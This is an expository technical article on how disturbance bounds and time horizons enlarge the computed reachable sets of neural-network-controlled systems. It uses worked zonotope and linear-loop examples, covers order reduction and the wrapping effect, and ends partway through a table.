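# How disturbance bounds and time horizons enlarge the reachable sets of neural feedback loops

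## Reachable sets, disturbances and failed proofs

A neural feedback loop consists of a physical system, called the plant, and a neural network that controls it. The plant may be a car, an aircraft, a pendulum or a docking spacecraft. At regular intervals the network receives the plant's state, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, and returns a control input such as an acceleration or a torque. That input changes the state, and the network receives the new state at the next interval. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) uses this name; other authors write "neural-network controlled system" or "neural feedback system" for the same arrangement.

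Reachability analysis can prove such a loop safe. A program computes a set that contains every state the loop can reach, then checks that the set contains no unsafe states. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical task from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition between such programs. Two cars drive in line, the front car brakes, and a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the rear car's acceleration. The front car starts somewhere between positions 90 and 110, the rear car somewhere between 10 and 11, and their speeds are also slightly uncertain. The program has to show that the gap stays above a safe distance for 5 seconds, during which the network acts 50 times.

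Proofs of this kind often fail even when the loop is safe, because the computed set grows with each step until it includes unsafe states. How much it grows depends on the disturbance bound, which limits how hard unknown influences can push the plant, and on the horizon, the time or number of control steps that the proof has to cover. Some of the growth is real, because disturbances do scatter the states, and the rest comes from the computation.

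### The loop and its disturbances

In discrete time the loop follows the rule

x(k+1) = f(x(k), N(x(k)), w(k)), with w(k) in W for every k.

Here x(k) is the state at control step k, N is the network, f describes the plant, and w(k) is the disturbance. The set W contains every value the disturbance may take, and its size is the disturbance bound. At every step w(k) may take any value in W, regardless of earlier values. The model assigns no probabilities to these values. Everett and colleagues, for instance, assume that only the limits of the noise are known, not its distribution, so a proof has to cover every possible sequence, including the worst. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) give each step its own disturbance variable in *Closing the Loop*. Over 50 steps, the analysis has to cover 50 separate unknown disturbances as well as the unknown starting state.

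Many plants run in continuous time while the network updates the control input only at intervals. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) treats this case. The control input stays constant between updates, while the disturbance may take any value in W at every instant.

The w(k) in the rule above is a process disturbance, which acts on the plant itself, as a gust of wind does. Measurement noise instead changes the network's input. An error in a car's speed sensor, for example, does not directly change the car's speed, but it makes the network compute N(x(k) + v(k)) for some error v(k). The effect of this error depends on how steeply the network's output varies with its input. Everett and colleagues represent process disturbance and measurement noise separately in their equations and bound each one. An unknown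 constant, such as an unmeasured mass that stays the same for the whole run, differs from both because its effects at different steps cannot vary independently. Below, "disturbance" on its own means process disturbance.

### True reachable sets and enclosures

Let X be the set of allowed starting states. The true reachable set R(k) contains exactly the states that the loop can be in at step k. It starts from R(0) = X, and each later set follows from the one before:

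R(k+1) = all values f(x, N(x), w) with x in R(k) and w in W.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) note in *POLAR-Express* that computing reachable sets is undecidable for nonlinear systems in general, so no algorithm can solve every case. The network alone can make the exact answer impractical to compute. Kochdumper and colleagues point out that the exact output set of a network of ReLU neurons (which leave positive inputs unchanged and set negative ones to zero) may consist of 2^v convex pieces, where v is the number of neurons. With 100 neurons, that is about 10^30 pieces.

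Programs therefore compute an enclosure E(k), a simpler set that certainly contains R(k). The guarantee passes from step to step by induction. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives the induction for loops without disturbance, and it works the same way with one. E(0) contains X. If E(k) contains R(k), then applying the loop's rule to every state in E(k) with every disturbance in W produces a set that contains R(k+1), because adding inputs never removes outputs. If the program then chooses an E(k+1) that contains this set, E(k+1) also contains R(k+1).

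A safety proof must cover every reachable state. Simulation cannot do this because it tests only finitely many of the infinitely many possible starting states, whereas an enclosure contains every state reachable from them. If the enclosure of the gap between the two cars stays above the safe distance at every step, every possible gap does too.

An enclosure that contains an unsafe state does not prove that the system can reach one. Suppose the enclosure at step 40 includes a gap of zero. Some starting state and sequence of disturbances may lead to a collision, or the zero gap may lie in the excess, the part of E(40) outside R(40), which no run reaches. Proving danger requires either an actual run that reaches an unsafe state or an inner estimate, a set that contains only reachable states, with an unsafe state in it.

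### Zonotopes and other set forms

A program has to store its sets in some form, and the form decides which operations are exact. Much of the work on neural feedback loops uses zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g1, …, gp, its generators. It contains every point

c + a1·g1 + … + ap·gp, where each factor ai lies between −1 and 1.

The result is a convex set, symmetric about its centre. Its order is the number of generators divided by the number of state dimensions.

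Computing reachable sets with zonotopes relies mainly on two operations, linear maps and Minkowski sums, both of which give exact results. *RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) gives the rules for both. A linear map multiplies the centre and each generator by a matrix. The Minkowski sum of two sets, written ⊕, is the set of all sums of one element from each. For zonotopes, one adds the centres and joins the lists of generators.

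For example, the state of a cart on a rail is (position, velocity). The cart starts with position between 1 and 3 and velocity between −1 and 1, which is a square with centre (2, 0), generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), and area 4. One time step maps (position, velocity) to (position + velocity, velocity). This map is linear and changes the generators to (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the square becomes a parallelogram, still with area 4. A disturbance then changes the velocity by up to 0.5 either way. The disturbance set is a zonotope with centre (0, 0) and the single generator (0, 0.5). The Minkowski sum of the parallelogram and the disturbance set has generators (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0.5). It is a hexagon with area 8 and order 3/2, and it is exactly the set of states that the cart can reach after this step.

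Here the disturbance has doubled the area, and the cart can reach every state in the added region. If the program instead stores the smallest upright box around the hexagon, positions run from 0 to 4 and velocities from −1.5 to 1.5, so the area is 12. The extra 4 comes from replacing the hexagon with a box. For example, the box includes a cart at position 0 with velocity 1.5, but a cart can only get to position 0 by moving backwards at full speed, and the disturbance can then raise its velocity to at most −0.5.

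Boxes, which store only a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate, require the least computation. They discard every relationship between coordinates, and Akinwande and colleagues also point out that boxing the true set at each step accumulates error when the set rotates.

Polynomial zonotopes extend zonotopes by letting products and powers of shared factors scale some of the generators, for example a1³·a2 in place of a1. They can take curved, non-convex shapes, so they suit the output of a neural network better than any convex set does.

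A Taylor model is a polynomial plus a remainder interval that bounds the polynomial's error. In the tools that Wang and colleagues favour, the polynomial's variables are the starting state and time, so the set approximately records where each starting state leads.

### One step of the analysis

Suppose the program has the enclosure E(k) and needs E(k+1).

The program first computes a set that contains every control input the network can return for a state in E(k), usually by a relaxation, which replaces each neuron's nonlinear function with simple upper and lower bounds. The size of the next reachable set depends heavily on whether this step keeps the link between state and input. Take a plant with x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the network return exactly u = −x/2. With the link kept, the next state is x/2 and lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If the program keeps only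 the range of u, from −0.5 to 0.5, it has to combine every state with every input, and the computed range for the next state becomes −1.5 to 1.5, three times as wide as the true range. Everett and colleagues reject the range-only method because a real loop would hardly ever apply both extremes of control at the same state. They instead bound the control input by linear functions of the measurement.

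Next the program propagates the set through the plant. In Krsmanović and colleagues' simplified algorithm, it approximates the dynamics near one point of the set by a matrix M, applies M to the set, and adds a set L large enough to contain the approximation error. For a continuous-time plant, Kochdumper and colleagues append the control input to the state as extra coordinates that stay constant during the interval, so the computation propagates each state with its own input.

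Then comes the disturbance. If it simply adds to the state, the program takes the Minkowski sum with W, as in the cart example.

Last, the program simplifies the set. L and W have both brought new generators, and without a check the list would get longer at every step. So the program puts a somewhat larger zonotope with fewer generators in its place, an operation known as order reduction. If M now stands for the linear part of the whole loop, network included, and L for all the approximation errors, the step reads

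E(k+1) = reduce(M·E(k) ⊕ L ⊕ W).

The program checks E(k+1) against the safe region and starts again from there.

The formula also shows where the computed set can grow beyond the states the system can actually reach. Adding W is exact as long as the disturbance is additive. L contains errors that occur at some states, but the Minkowski sum combines each error with every state in the set, and most of those combinations never occur. The reduction adds excess by design. M also acts on the excess in E(k) from earlier steps, and may shrink or stretch it.

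### Three events that share a name

Researchers say that a reachable set "blows up" or "explodes" in three different situations, and the remedy differs in each.

Sometimes the true reachable set leaves the safe region. In ARCH-COMP's disturbance-free airplane benchmark, three velocities and three angles each start anywhere between 0 and 1, and the sideways position and the angles have to stay between −1 and 1 for 2 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues report that when JuliaReach was run from the highest value of every coordinate, the sideways position went out of bounds within seven control periods. A tighter enclosure can't fix this, so the controller, the set of starting states or the requirement has to change.

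In other cases, the computed enclosure leaves the allowed region although the true reachable set stays inside. One of the competition's double pendulum benchmarks requires four variables that start between 1 and 1.3 to stay between −1.7 and 2 for one second. The tool CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, could neither prove nor disprove this. JuliaReach proved it after splitting the initial set into 72 boxes, and CROWN-Reach, a tool that combines Taylor models with linear bounds on the network, proved it with 225 pieces. These proofs show that CORA's failure was due to its enclosure and not to the loop itself. The right response in such cases is a better computation, which usually takes longer. JuliaReach needed about 14 minutes, while CORA stopped after less than 6 seconds.

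The enclosure may grow until the computation fails. A large set makes the approximations worse, which makes the next set larger, and after some steps the numbers are useless. Xie and Alanwar count a run as failed if, before the last step, the enclosure's radius passes a fixed threshold or some value is no longer a finite number. Krsmanović and colleagues likewise mark runs that ended in a "set explosion". Such a failure can occur whether the loop is safe or unsafe.

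Sometimes it is unclear which of these has happened. On the competition's spacecraft docking benchmark, CORA's simulated runs look stable, but its reachable set explodes over the 40 seconds. This suggests that the computed set overestimates the true one. However, no tool in the 2026 competition proved the property for the full set of starting states, and the simulations could have missed a run that violates it.

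### Verified, falsified, unknown

ARCH-COMP's tools report one of three verdicts. *Verified* means that the enclosures meet the requirement over the whole horizon. Proving safety requires every enclosure to avoid the unsafe states, while proving that the system reaches a goal requires the enclosure at some suitable time to lie entirely inside the goal. The proof covers all starting states and disturbance sequences that the model allows, but not disturbances outside W.

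*Falsified* means that the tool has found a violation, and a single violating run is enough. Ordinary simulation has small numerical errors, so a run that barely crosses the limit might be an artefact. CORA therefore repeats a violating run as a reachability computation and reports the violation only if the computed set confirms it. JuliaReach also encloses its counterexamples this way.

*Unknown* covers every other result. Akinwande and colleagues call it inconclusive and stress that it does not imply an unsafe system. Xie and Alanwar write that it "carries no information", since it occurs with unsafe loops and with safe loops whose enclosures are too loose. This is true of safety, but the step at which the enclosure left the safe region and the direction in which it left are still useful for improving the analysis.

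A tool's verdict holds only for the model it analysed. On the single pendulum benchmark, immrax reported a violation, while CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified the property. These results do not conflict, because immrax assumes that the network acts continuously, and the other three tools modelled it as acting every 0.05 seconds.

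## How far the disturbance really spreads the states

Near a steady operating point, such as a car holding a constant speed, a neural feedback loop behaves almost like a linear system. Let x(k) be the state's deviation from that point. The loop then follows

x(k+1) = A x(k) + w(k), with w(k) in W.

A small deviation affects the plant's next state directly and also through the network, which changes the control input in response. The matrix A combines both effects. If the plant is linear and the network uses ReLU neurons, this model is exact as long as no neuron switches on or off, because the network's output is then a linear function of its input plus a constant.

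For such a loop the true reachable set has a formula, and every bit of growth in it is real.

### The exact formula

Applying the rule repeatedly gives

x(1) = A x(0) + w(0)

x(2) = A² x(0) + A w(0) + w(1)

x(k) = A^k x(0) + w(k−1) + A w(k−2) + … + A^(k−1) w(0).

Since the starting state and the disturbances vary independently, the set of all possible results is a Minkowski sum:

R(k) = A^k X ⊕ W ⊕ A W ⊕ A² W ⊕ … ⊕ A^(k−1) W.

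The one-step version, R(k+1) = A R(k) ⊕ W, appears in *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) and produces the same sets.

The first term, A^k X, is what remains of the uncertainty about the initial state. The other terms come from the disturbance, and A^i W is the current effect of a disturbance that occurred i steps before the latest one. At any fixed horizon, the sum of these disturbance terms is proportional to the disturbance bound, so doubling W doubles the sum. The whole set grows by a smaller factor because A^k X does not change.

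### Decay, balance and instability

The horizon has a much less uniform effect. Take a loop with a single state, x(k+1) = a·x(k) + w(k), where a is positive and w(k) lies between −w̄ and w̄. The disturbance part of R(k) is an interval around zero with radius

w̄ (1 + a + a² + … + a^(k−1)).

This geometric series equals w̄(1 − a^k)/(1 − a) if a ≠ 1, and k·w̄ if a = 1. With w̄ = 0.01, the radius changes as follows.

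| Steps | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

At a = 0.9, the effect of each disturbance shrinks by a tenth per step, so the radius never exceeds 0.1. At a = 1, each disturbance keeps its full size, and the radius grows by 0.01 every step. At a = 1.1, the oldest disturbances contribute the most to the radius because the loop has amplified them the longest.

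How much a smaller disturbance bound helps a proof depends on these differences. If a = 1, halving w̄ doubles the number of steps before the radius reaches a given limit. If a = 1.1, halving w̄ adds only about seven steps, however long the horizon already is. If a = 0.9, halving w̄ can make a proof that fails at step 20 hold for all time.

With several states, the eigenvalues of A replace a. If all of them are smaller than 1 in absolute value, the disturbance part converges to a limiting set, the infinite sum W ⊕ A W ⊕ A² W ⊕ …. Control theorists call this the minimal robust positively invariant set. A state inside it stays inside under every allowed disturbance, and no smaller closed set has this property. Trodden (2015), in *A One-step Approach to Computing a Polytopic Robust Positively Invariant Set*, also describes it as the set of states that the disturbance can reach from the origin.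 An infinite sum of sets rarely has an exact finite form (*Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes*, 2020), so programs usually have to approximate it from outside.

Eigenvalues of exactly 1 can produce faster growth than the table suggests. The uncontrolled cart from the earlier example maps (position, velocity) to (position + velocity, velocity), and this map has the eigenvalue 1 twice but only one eigenvector. A disturbance of up to 0.5 in velocity at each step spreads the velocity by 5 either way after 10 steps, but it spreads the position by 22.5 either way, because each change in velocity keeps moving the cart at every later step. The position's radius grows with the square of the horizon. A controller that barely holds a vehicle in place comes close to this case.

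### A rotating example

Many controlled systems swing around their target as they settle. A simple model is a loop with two states in which A rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a tenth:

A = 0.9 · [cos 45°, −sin 45°; sin 45°, cos 45°].

Let each state start between −0.1 and 0.1, and let the disturbance change each state by up to 0.01 per step, so X and W are both squares. We measure the radius per axis, which is the largest value that one coordinate can take.

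After an even number i of 45-degree turns, a square's sides are parallel to the axes, and its radius along each axis is its original radius times 0.9^i. After an odd number, its corners point along the axes, so the radius is also multiplied by √2. Summing these radii gives the exact figures.

| Step | From the starting set | From the disturbance | Total radius per axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1000 | 0 | 0.1000 |
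| 1 | 0.1273 | 0.0100 | 0.1373 |
| 2 | 0.0810 | 0.0227 | 0.1037 |
| 3 | 0.1031 | 0.0308 | 0.1339 |
| 4 | 0.0656 | 0.0411 | 0.1067 |
| 5 | 0.0835 | 0.0477 | 0.1312 |
| 10 | 0.0349 | 0.0779 | 0.1128 |
| 20 | 0.0122 | 0.1051 | 0.1172 |
| 50 | 0.0005 | 0.1190 | 0.1195 |

Separate rounding causes the small mismatch at step 20. The radius peaks at 0.137 after one step, then alternates between higher values at odd steps and lower values at even steps before settling at 0.1196. By then, nearly all of the radius comes from the disturbance rather than the starting set. With a disturbance bound of 0.02, the radius would settle at 0.239.

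The alternation comes only from the corners of the squares. If X and W were discs with radii 0.1 and 0.01, the reachable set would be a disc of radius exactly 0.1 at every step, because the loop shrinks the radius by a tenth and the disturbance adds 0.01. A program that draws a new upright box around the set after each step computes a radius that grows without limit, although the true reachable set stays bounded.

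An unknown constant of the same size, at most 0.01 in each coordinate, would spread the states much less. The rotation would make its older and newer effects partly cancel, and the radius would settle at 0.019. A varying disturbance can reverse direction in time with the rotation so that its effects add up, which spreads the states more than six times as far. Modelling a fixed unknown as a varying disturbance therefore enlarges even the exact reachable set.

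### Temporary growth in stable loops

Eigenvalues below 1 guarantee that a single disturbance eventually fades. They do not guarantee that it fades from the start. Saiprasad, Troude and Sornette (2026), in *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series*, give a small example in continuous time:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + α x₂, dx₂/dt = −2 x₂.

The eigenvalues are −1 and −2 for every α, so the continuous-time system is stable. If it starts at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the second state drives the first as it decays, giving x₁(t) = α(e^(−t) − e^(−2t)). The first state rises to α/4 at time 0.69, then decays toward zero. With α = 10, an initial deviation of 1 in x₂ therefore produces a deviation of 2.5 in x₁.

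When disturbances recur, each one is amplified in this way. If a disturbance of up to w̄ acts on both states at every instant, adding up the responses over time gives a limiting radius of (1 + α/2)·w̄ for the first state. This radius is 6w̄ with α = 10 and w̄ with α = 0, although the two loops have identical eigenvalues. Saiprasad and colleagues see the same effect in simulations with random forcing, where the coupled system shows bursts along one direction.

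Growth of this kind requires eigenvectors that are not perpendicular to each other. Matrices with perpendicular eigenvectors are called normal, and the scaled rotation above is one of them, so no deviation in that example ever gets longer. For other matrices the Kreiss constant gives an estimate. It is the largest value of

(|z| − 1) · ‖(zI − A)⁻¹‖

over complex numbers z with |z| > 1, where ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. According to *Computing the Kreiss Constant of a Matrix* (2019), it equals 1 for every normal matrix whose eigenvalues do not exceed 1 in size. The Kreiss matrix theorem, as *Fast Interpolation-based Globality Certificates for Computing Kreiss Constants* (2019) states it, places the peak of ‖A^k‖ between the Kreiss constant and e·n times that constant, where n is the number of states. For two states this leaves a factor of 5.4 open and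 for twelve states a factor of 33, so over a short horizon it is more informative to compute the powers of A directly.

The reachable set of a stable loop can grow temporarily during the first steps, even without any computational error. A proof can still fail when the set is largest.

### The Lipschitz bound for nonlinear loops

Most plants and all useful networks are nonlinear, and the exact formula then no longer holds. The true reachable set may not even be convex, as Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets*, point out. (Their own method computes its convex hull for some nonlinear loops.) A simple bound is still available. Suppose that two states at distance d, under the same disturbance, are never more than L·d apart one step later, and that the disturbance itself moves the next state by at most w̄. The number L is a Lipschitz constant of the loop. Now compare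 any run with an undisturbed run from the centre of the starting set. If r(k) is the largest possible distance between the two at step k, then

r(k+1) ≤ L·r(k) + w̄,

and therefore

r(k) ≤ L^k·r(0) + w̄(1 + L + … + L^(k−1)).

This is the scalar formula with L in place of a. It is a valid enclosure for any horizon and takes almost no time to compute, but it is often useless because L is a worst case in several respects.

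L must be at least as large as the loop's steepest slope anywhere in the region of interest, and the bound uses L at every step. If the network's output changes sharply near one decision boundary, the loop has a large L even if most runs never come near that boundary.

How distance is measured matters just as much. In the rotating example, with Euclidean distance, L is 0.9 and the bound stays at 0.141 forever, barely above the true peak of 0.137. If distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, L is 0.9·√2, or about 1.27, and the same loop appears unstable. A good distance measure for a nonlinear loop is not easy to find.

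The bound is loosest when L comes from separate constants for the plant and the network. For example, the plant x(k+1) = 1.1·x(k) + u(k) + w(k) is unstable without control, but a network that returns u = −0.2x gives a = 0.9, the stable case in the first table. With w̄ = 0.01, the radius after 50 steps is 0.099. The separate constants, 1.1 and 0.2, don't include the sign of the network's response, so a bound based only on them must allow for the network amplifying the state. It uses L = 1.1 + 0.2 = 1.3 and gives a radius of about 16,600.

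*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) proves a sharper bound for enclosures in continuous time. In this bound, the starting uncertainty scales with e^(ct) and the disturbance adds a term that scales with (e^(ct) − 1)/c. Another term of the same form accounts for growth that the computation adds through its error in bounding the network. Unlike a Lipschitz constant, the rate c can be negative. For dx/dt = −x, the Lipschitz constant is 1, which allows growth like e^t, while c is −1, which gives the actual decay like e^(−t). When c is negative, the disturbance term levels off, as it does for a = 0.9.

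However, c is hard to compute for a loop that contains a large network, so Harapanahalli and colleagues also give a simple upper limit for it. This limit is the plant's own rate plus the product of the control input's effect and the network's Lipschitz constant. It has the same weakness as the 1.3 above, because it can never fall below the plant's own rate. For a plant that is unstable without control, it therefore always predicts exponential growth, however well the network stabilizes the plant.

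Similar results appear in work on model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans ahead and keeps a safety margin around its plan. *A robust adaptive model predictive control framework for nonlinear uncertain systems* (2019) compares margins based on Lipschitz constants with margins based on how fast a stabilising controller brings neighbouring runs together. The Lipschitz constant is often much the larger of the two, and the margins based on it become too wide to be useful over long horizons. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) avoids the closed loop's constant, which it describes as difficult to capture, by comparing two runs that receive identical control inputs, so that only the plant's constant matters. This method does not carry over to a neural feedback loop, because the network reacts to the disturbed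 state, and this reaction is usually what keeps the states together.

### When a larger disturbance breaks the loop

In a linear model, the largest reachable deviation grows in proportion to the disturbance bound w̄, but in a real loop it can grow faster or slower. In the system dx/dt = −x³ + w, the restoring force grows with the cube of the distance from zero, so the largest reachable deviation approaches the cube root of w̄. Multiplying w̄ by eight therefore only doubles this limit.

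Departures in the other direction are more dangerous. Every actuator, such as a brake, motor or rudder, saturates at some limit. If the control input in the earlier plant, x(k+1) = 1.1·x(k) + u(k) + w(k) with u = −0.2x, can't exceed 0.1 in size, the limit takes effect once x passes 0.5. The loop has a = 0.9 up to that point, but beyond it the control input stays at its maximum and each further deviation grows by a tenth per step. Starting from zero, the largest deviation after 50 steps is as follows.

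| Disturbance bound | Linear formula | True radius with saturation | Starting states that remain bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.099 | up to 0.9 |
| 0.02 | 0.199 | 0.199 | up to 0.8 |
| 0.04 | 0.398 | 0.398 | up to 0.6 |
| 0.06 | 0.597 | 2.72 | none |
| 0.08 | 0.796 | 14.7 | none |

The linear formula is exact for disturbance bounds up to 0.05. Just above that bound, a persistent disturbance pushes the state past 0.5, and the loop never recovers.

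The last column shows a second effect. Without disturbance, the loop returns to zero from any state below 1. As the disturbance bound rises, the range of safe starting states shrinks, well before anything unusual appears in the radius from zero. *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu, 2026) defines the general form of this range, called the safe robust domain of attraction. It contains the starting states from which the system stays within its constraints and converges to a given invariant set under every disturbance sequence.

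Networks can lose control even without saturation. Training usually covers a limited region of states, and nothing ensures that the network will stabilise the plant outside it. *Layered Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Robust Stabilization of Hybrid Systems* (2025) describes the same danger for a conventional controller designed around one operating point, which may stabilise the system near that point while the disturbance spreads the states beyond the region where the controller works. Temporary amplification makes this more likely. *Optimizing the Kreiss constant* (2019) notes that large transients can trigger nonlinear effects that cause instability, even in loops whose eigenvalues indicate strong damping.

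One can check in advance whether a given disturbance bound is small enough. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on using a neural network verifier for control problems, gives a sufficient condition. It needs a function V(x) that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and that satisfies

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ψ(w)

for all states with V(x) ≤ ρ. Here κ is the fraction of V that the loop removes per step, and ψ(w) measures the disturbance and never exceeds ν. If ν/κ ≤ ρ, and no step from this set leaves the box on which the verifier checks the condition, every run that starts in the set stays there for any number of steps. In the saturated example one can take V(x) = |x|, ψ(w) = |w|, κ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, and the condition allows disturbances up to 0.05, which is exactly where the loop breaks. In general the condition may be stricter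 than necessary, and someone first has to find a suitable V.

A better network could tolerate disturbances above 0.05 with the same actuator. For example, the control input u = −1.1x cancels the deviation at each step and leaves only the latest disturbance, so the state never exceeds w̄. This works as long as 1.1·w̄ is at most 0.1, which allows w̄ up to 0.091. Beyond that value, no controller can succeed. Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025) prove such limits for linear plants in general in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*. If the plant has a real eigenvalue λ of at least 1, the critical disturbance is the strongest effect of the control input in the corresponding direction, divided by λ. The size of the region in which the state has to stay makes no difference unless the region is very small. A disturbance as strong as the control input could cancel it, and in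 an unstable plant a slightly weaker disturbance is enough because the deviation also grows on its own.

For a stable plant, the size of the permitted region does affect the critical disturbance. With λ = 0.9, the same control limit of 0.1 and a permitted range from −1 to 1, Trodden and colleagues' formula gives a critical disturbance of 0.2. Half of this comes from the control input and half from the plant's own tendency to return toward zero.

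## Adding up disturbances and simplifying the set

In a linear loop, the exact reachable set gains one more disturbance term, A^i W, at every step. Zonotopes can represent this growing sum exactly, so adding disturbances never introduces states that the loop can't reach. But each added term lengthens the list of generators, so the computation takes more memory and time.

Unreachable states enter when order reduction shortens the list, and the next step transforms them along with the real ones.

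### How fast the list grows

Consider a plant with 4 states, a box of starting states and a disturbance that acts on each state separately. The starting box has 4 generators. Each step multiplies the existing generators by A, which leaves their number unchanged, and appends 4 new ones for the disturbance. After 50 steps the set has 4 + 50·4 = 204 generators, so its order is 204/4 = 51.

For this loop the program can keep all 204 generators, which take up less than 7 kilobytes. A list of the set's corners would be far longer. *Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Inputs* (Le Guernic, Girard and Maler, 2006) estimates that after n − 1 steps in d dimensions the set may have more than (2n)^(d−1)/√d corners. With d = 4 and n = 50, that is 500,000.

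The list can grow long enough to slow the computation when other operations add generators too. Relaxing the network can add one generator per neuron at each step, so a controller with five layers of 20 neurons could bring the total to about 5,200 after 50 steps. For continuous-time plants, programs also divide each control period into shorter steps, each of which can add more generators. Some calculations are slow even for short lists. Computing the exact volume of a zonotope in 4 dimensions requires one determinant for every choice of 4 generators, or about 70 million determinants for 204 generators.

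### Boxing, rotated boxes and absorption

The common reduction methods keep some generators unchanged and enclose the rest, the surplus, in something simpler.

Girard's method encloses the surplus in an upright box. The half-width of this box along axis i is

d_i = |g_1,i| + |g_2,i| + … , summed over all surplus generators,

so n states need n new generators, one per axis. To decide which generators to box, the method takes the sum of each generator's absolute entries and subtracts the largest one. It boxes the generators with the lowest results. A generator parallel to an axis scores zero, and boxing it adds nothing to the set. Combastel's variant boxes the shortest generators instead.

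Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the surplus generators extend most and least. If the columns of a matrix U are these directions, the PCA method replaces the surplus zonotope Z by

U · box(Uᵀ Z).

It rotates the surplus, draws the box and rotates back.

Scott's method, called absorption, adds no new generators. It picks n linearly independent generators as a basis and puts them in a matrix G*. Each surplus generator g is then a combination of basis generators, g = G*·v, with coefficients v = (G*)⁻¹ g. The method stretches the j-th basis generator by the factor

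1 + |v_1,j| + |v_2,j| + … , again summed over the surplus,

and deletes the surplus.

The cart's hexagon, with generators (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0.5), shows the difference. Reducing it to two generators gives these results.

| Method | Generators afterwards | Area |
|---|---|---|
| No reduction | (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 0.5) | 8 |
| Boxing | (2, 0), (0, 1.5) | 12 |
| PCA | (2.05, 1.42), (−0.70, 1.01) | 12.3 |
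| Absorption into (1, 0) and (1, 1) | (1.5, 0), (1.5, 1.5) | 9 |

PCA does slightly worse than plain boxing here, but it usually does better on random zonotopes. In *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes*, Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff generated 100 random zonotopes for each combination of dimension and order and reduced each to order 1. They measured the n-th root of the ratio of new to old volume, where n is the dimension. For six dimensions and order 2, boxing averaged 2.11 and PCA 1.71, or about 88 and 25 times the original volume. Trying every possible basis for absorption lowered the average to 1.26, or 4 times the original volume.

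That search is too slow to repeat at every step. In tests by Kopetzki and colleagues, it took 556 seconds on average for six dimensions and order 6, while PCA took about a millisecond. At that rate, a 50-step analysis would spend almost eight hours on reduction. With 20 or more dimensions, only boxing and PCA finished in a reasonable time.

Random zonotopes may exaggerate these differences. *Robust explicit model predictive control for hybrid linear systems with parameter uncertainties* (2023) compares reduction methods on sets from a model of a pendulum that can hit a wall. Boxing and PCA both increased the volume by 0.67% on average and by at most 2%, so the shape of the sets mattered more than the choice of method.

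Other work controls the loss more directly. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) minimises an upper bound on the Hausdorff distance between the original and reduced sets, which is the greatest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other. *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis* sets a limit on this distance, and the program keeps as many generators as needed to meet it.

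All these measures compare the sets before and after a single reduction. A proof also depends on what happens to the excess afterwards.

### The wrapping effect

Suppose a program boxes the whole set after every step. The enclosure E(k) is then a box, and a vector r(k) of half-widths describes its size. The next box has the half-widths

r(k+1) = |A|·r(k) + w̄,

where |A| is the matrix A with every entry replaced by its absolute value, and w̄ contains the half-widths of W. In the exact calculation, the starting set contributes |A^k|·r(0) after k steps. With boxing it contributes |A|^k·r(0), which is never smaller and often much larger. Positive and negative terms can cancel when the program multiplies A by itself. Once it has dropped the signs, they cannot.

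If A has no negative entries, boxing leaves the computed range of each coordinate exact. This is true of the uncontrolled cart, whose box contains unreachable corners but has the correct limits for position and velocity. Feedback usually introduces negative entries, since a controller pushes against deviations. If a network steers the cart with u = −0.2·position − 0.6·velocity, the loop has the matrix

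A = [1, 1; −0.2, 0.4].

Its eigenvalues have size 0.77, so the loop is stable. Without the minus sign, the larger eigenvalue is 1.24, and the computed boxes eventually grow by 24% per step.

Althoff and Krogh describe the wrapping effect as the propagation of over-approximations through successive time steps. Enclosing the reachable set in a box may add little error at one step, but each later step enlarges the error from earlier boxes. Le Guernic, Girard and Maler warn that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

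### The rotating example with boxes

The rotating loop from the previous section turns the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a tenth at each step. The state starts in a square of radius 0.1 per axis, and with a disturbance bound of 0.01, the true reachable set's radius never exceeds 0.137 on either axis.

Now let the program box the set after every step. Each new upright box has to contain the corners of the turned square. Every entry of |A| is 0.9·cos 45°, or about 0.64, so the radius follows

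r(k+1) = 1.27·r(k) + w̄.

The factor 1.27 is the real shrinkage factor, 0.9, times the √2 that each new box introduces. The computed radius changes as follows.

| Step | No disturbance | Disturbance bound 0.01 | Disturbance bound 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.137 | 0.147 |
| 2 | 0.162 | 0.185 | 0.207 |
| 3 | 0.206 | 0.245 | 0.284 |
| 4 | 0.262 | 0.322 | 0.382 |
| 5 | 0.334 | 0.420 | 0.506 |
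| 6 | 0.425 | 0.544 | 0.664 |
| 7 | 0.541 | 0.703 | 0.865 |
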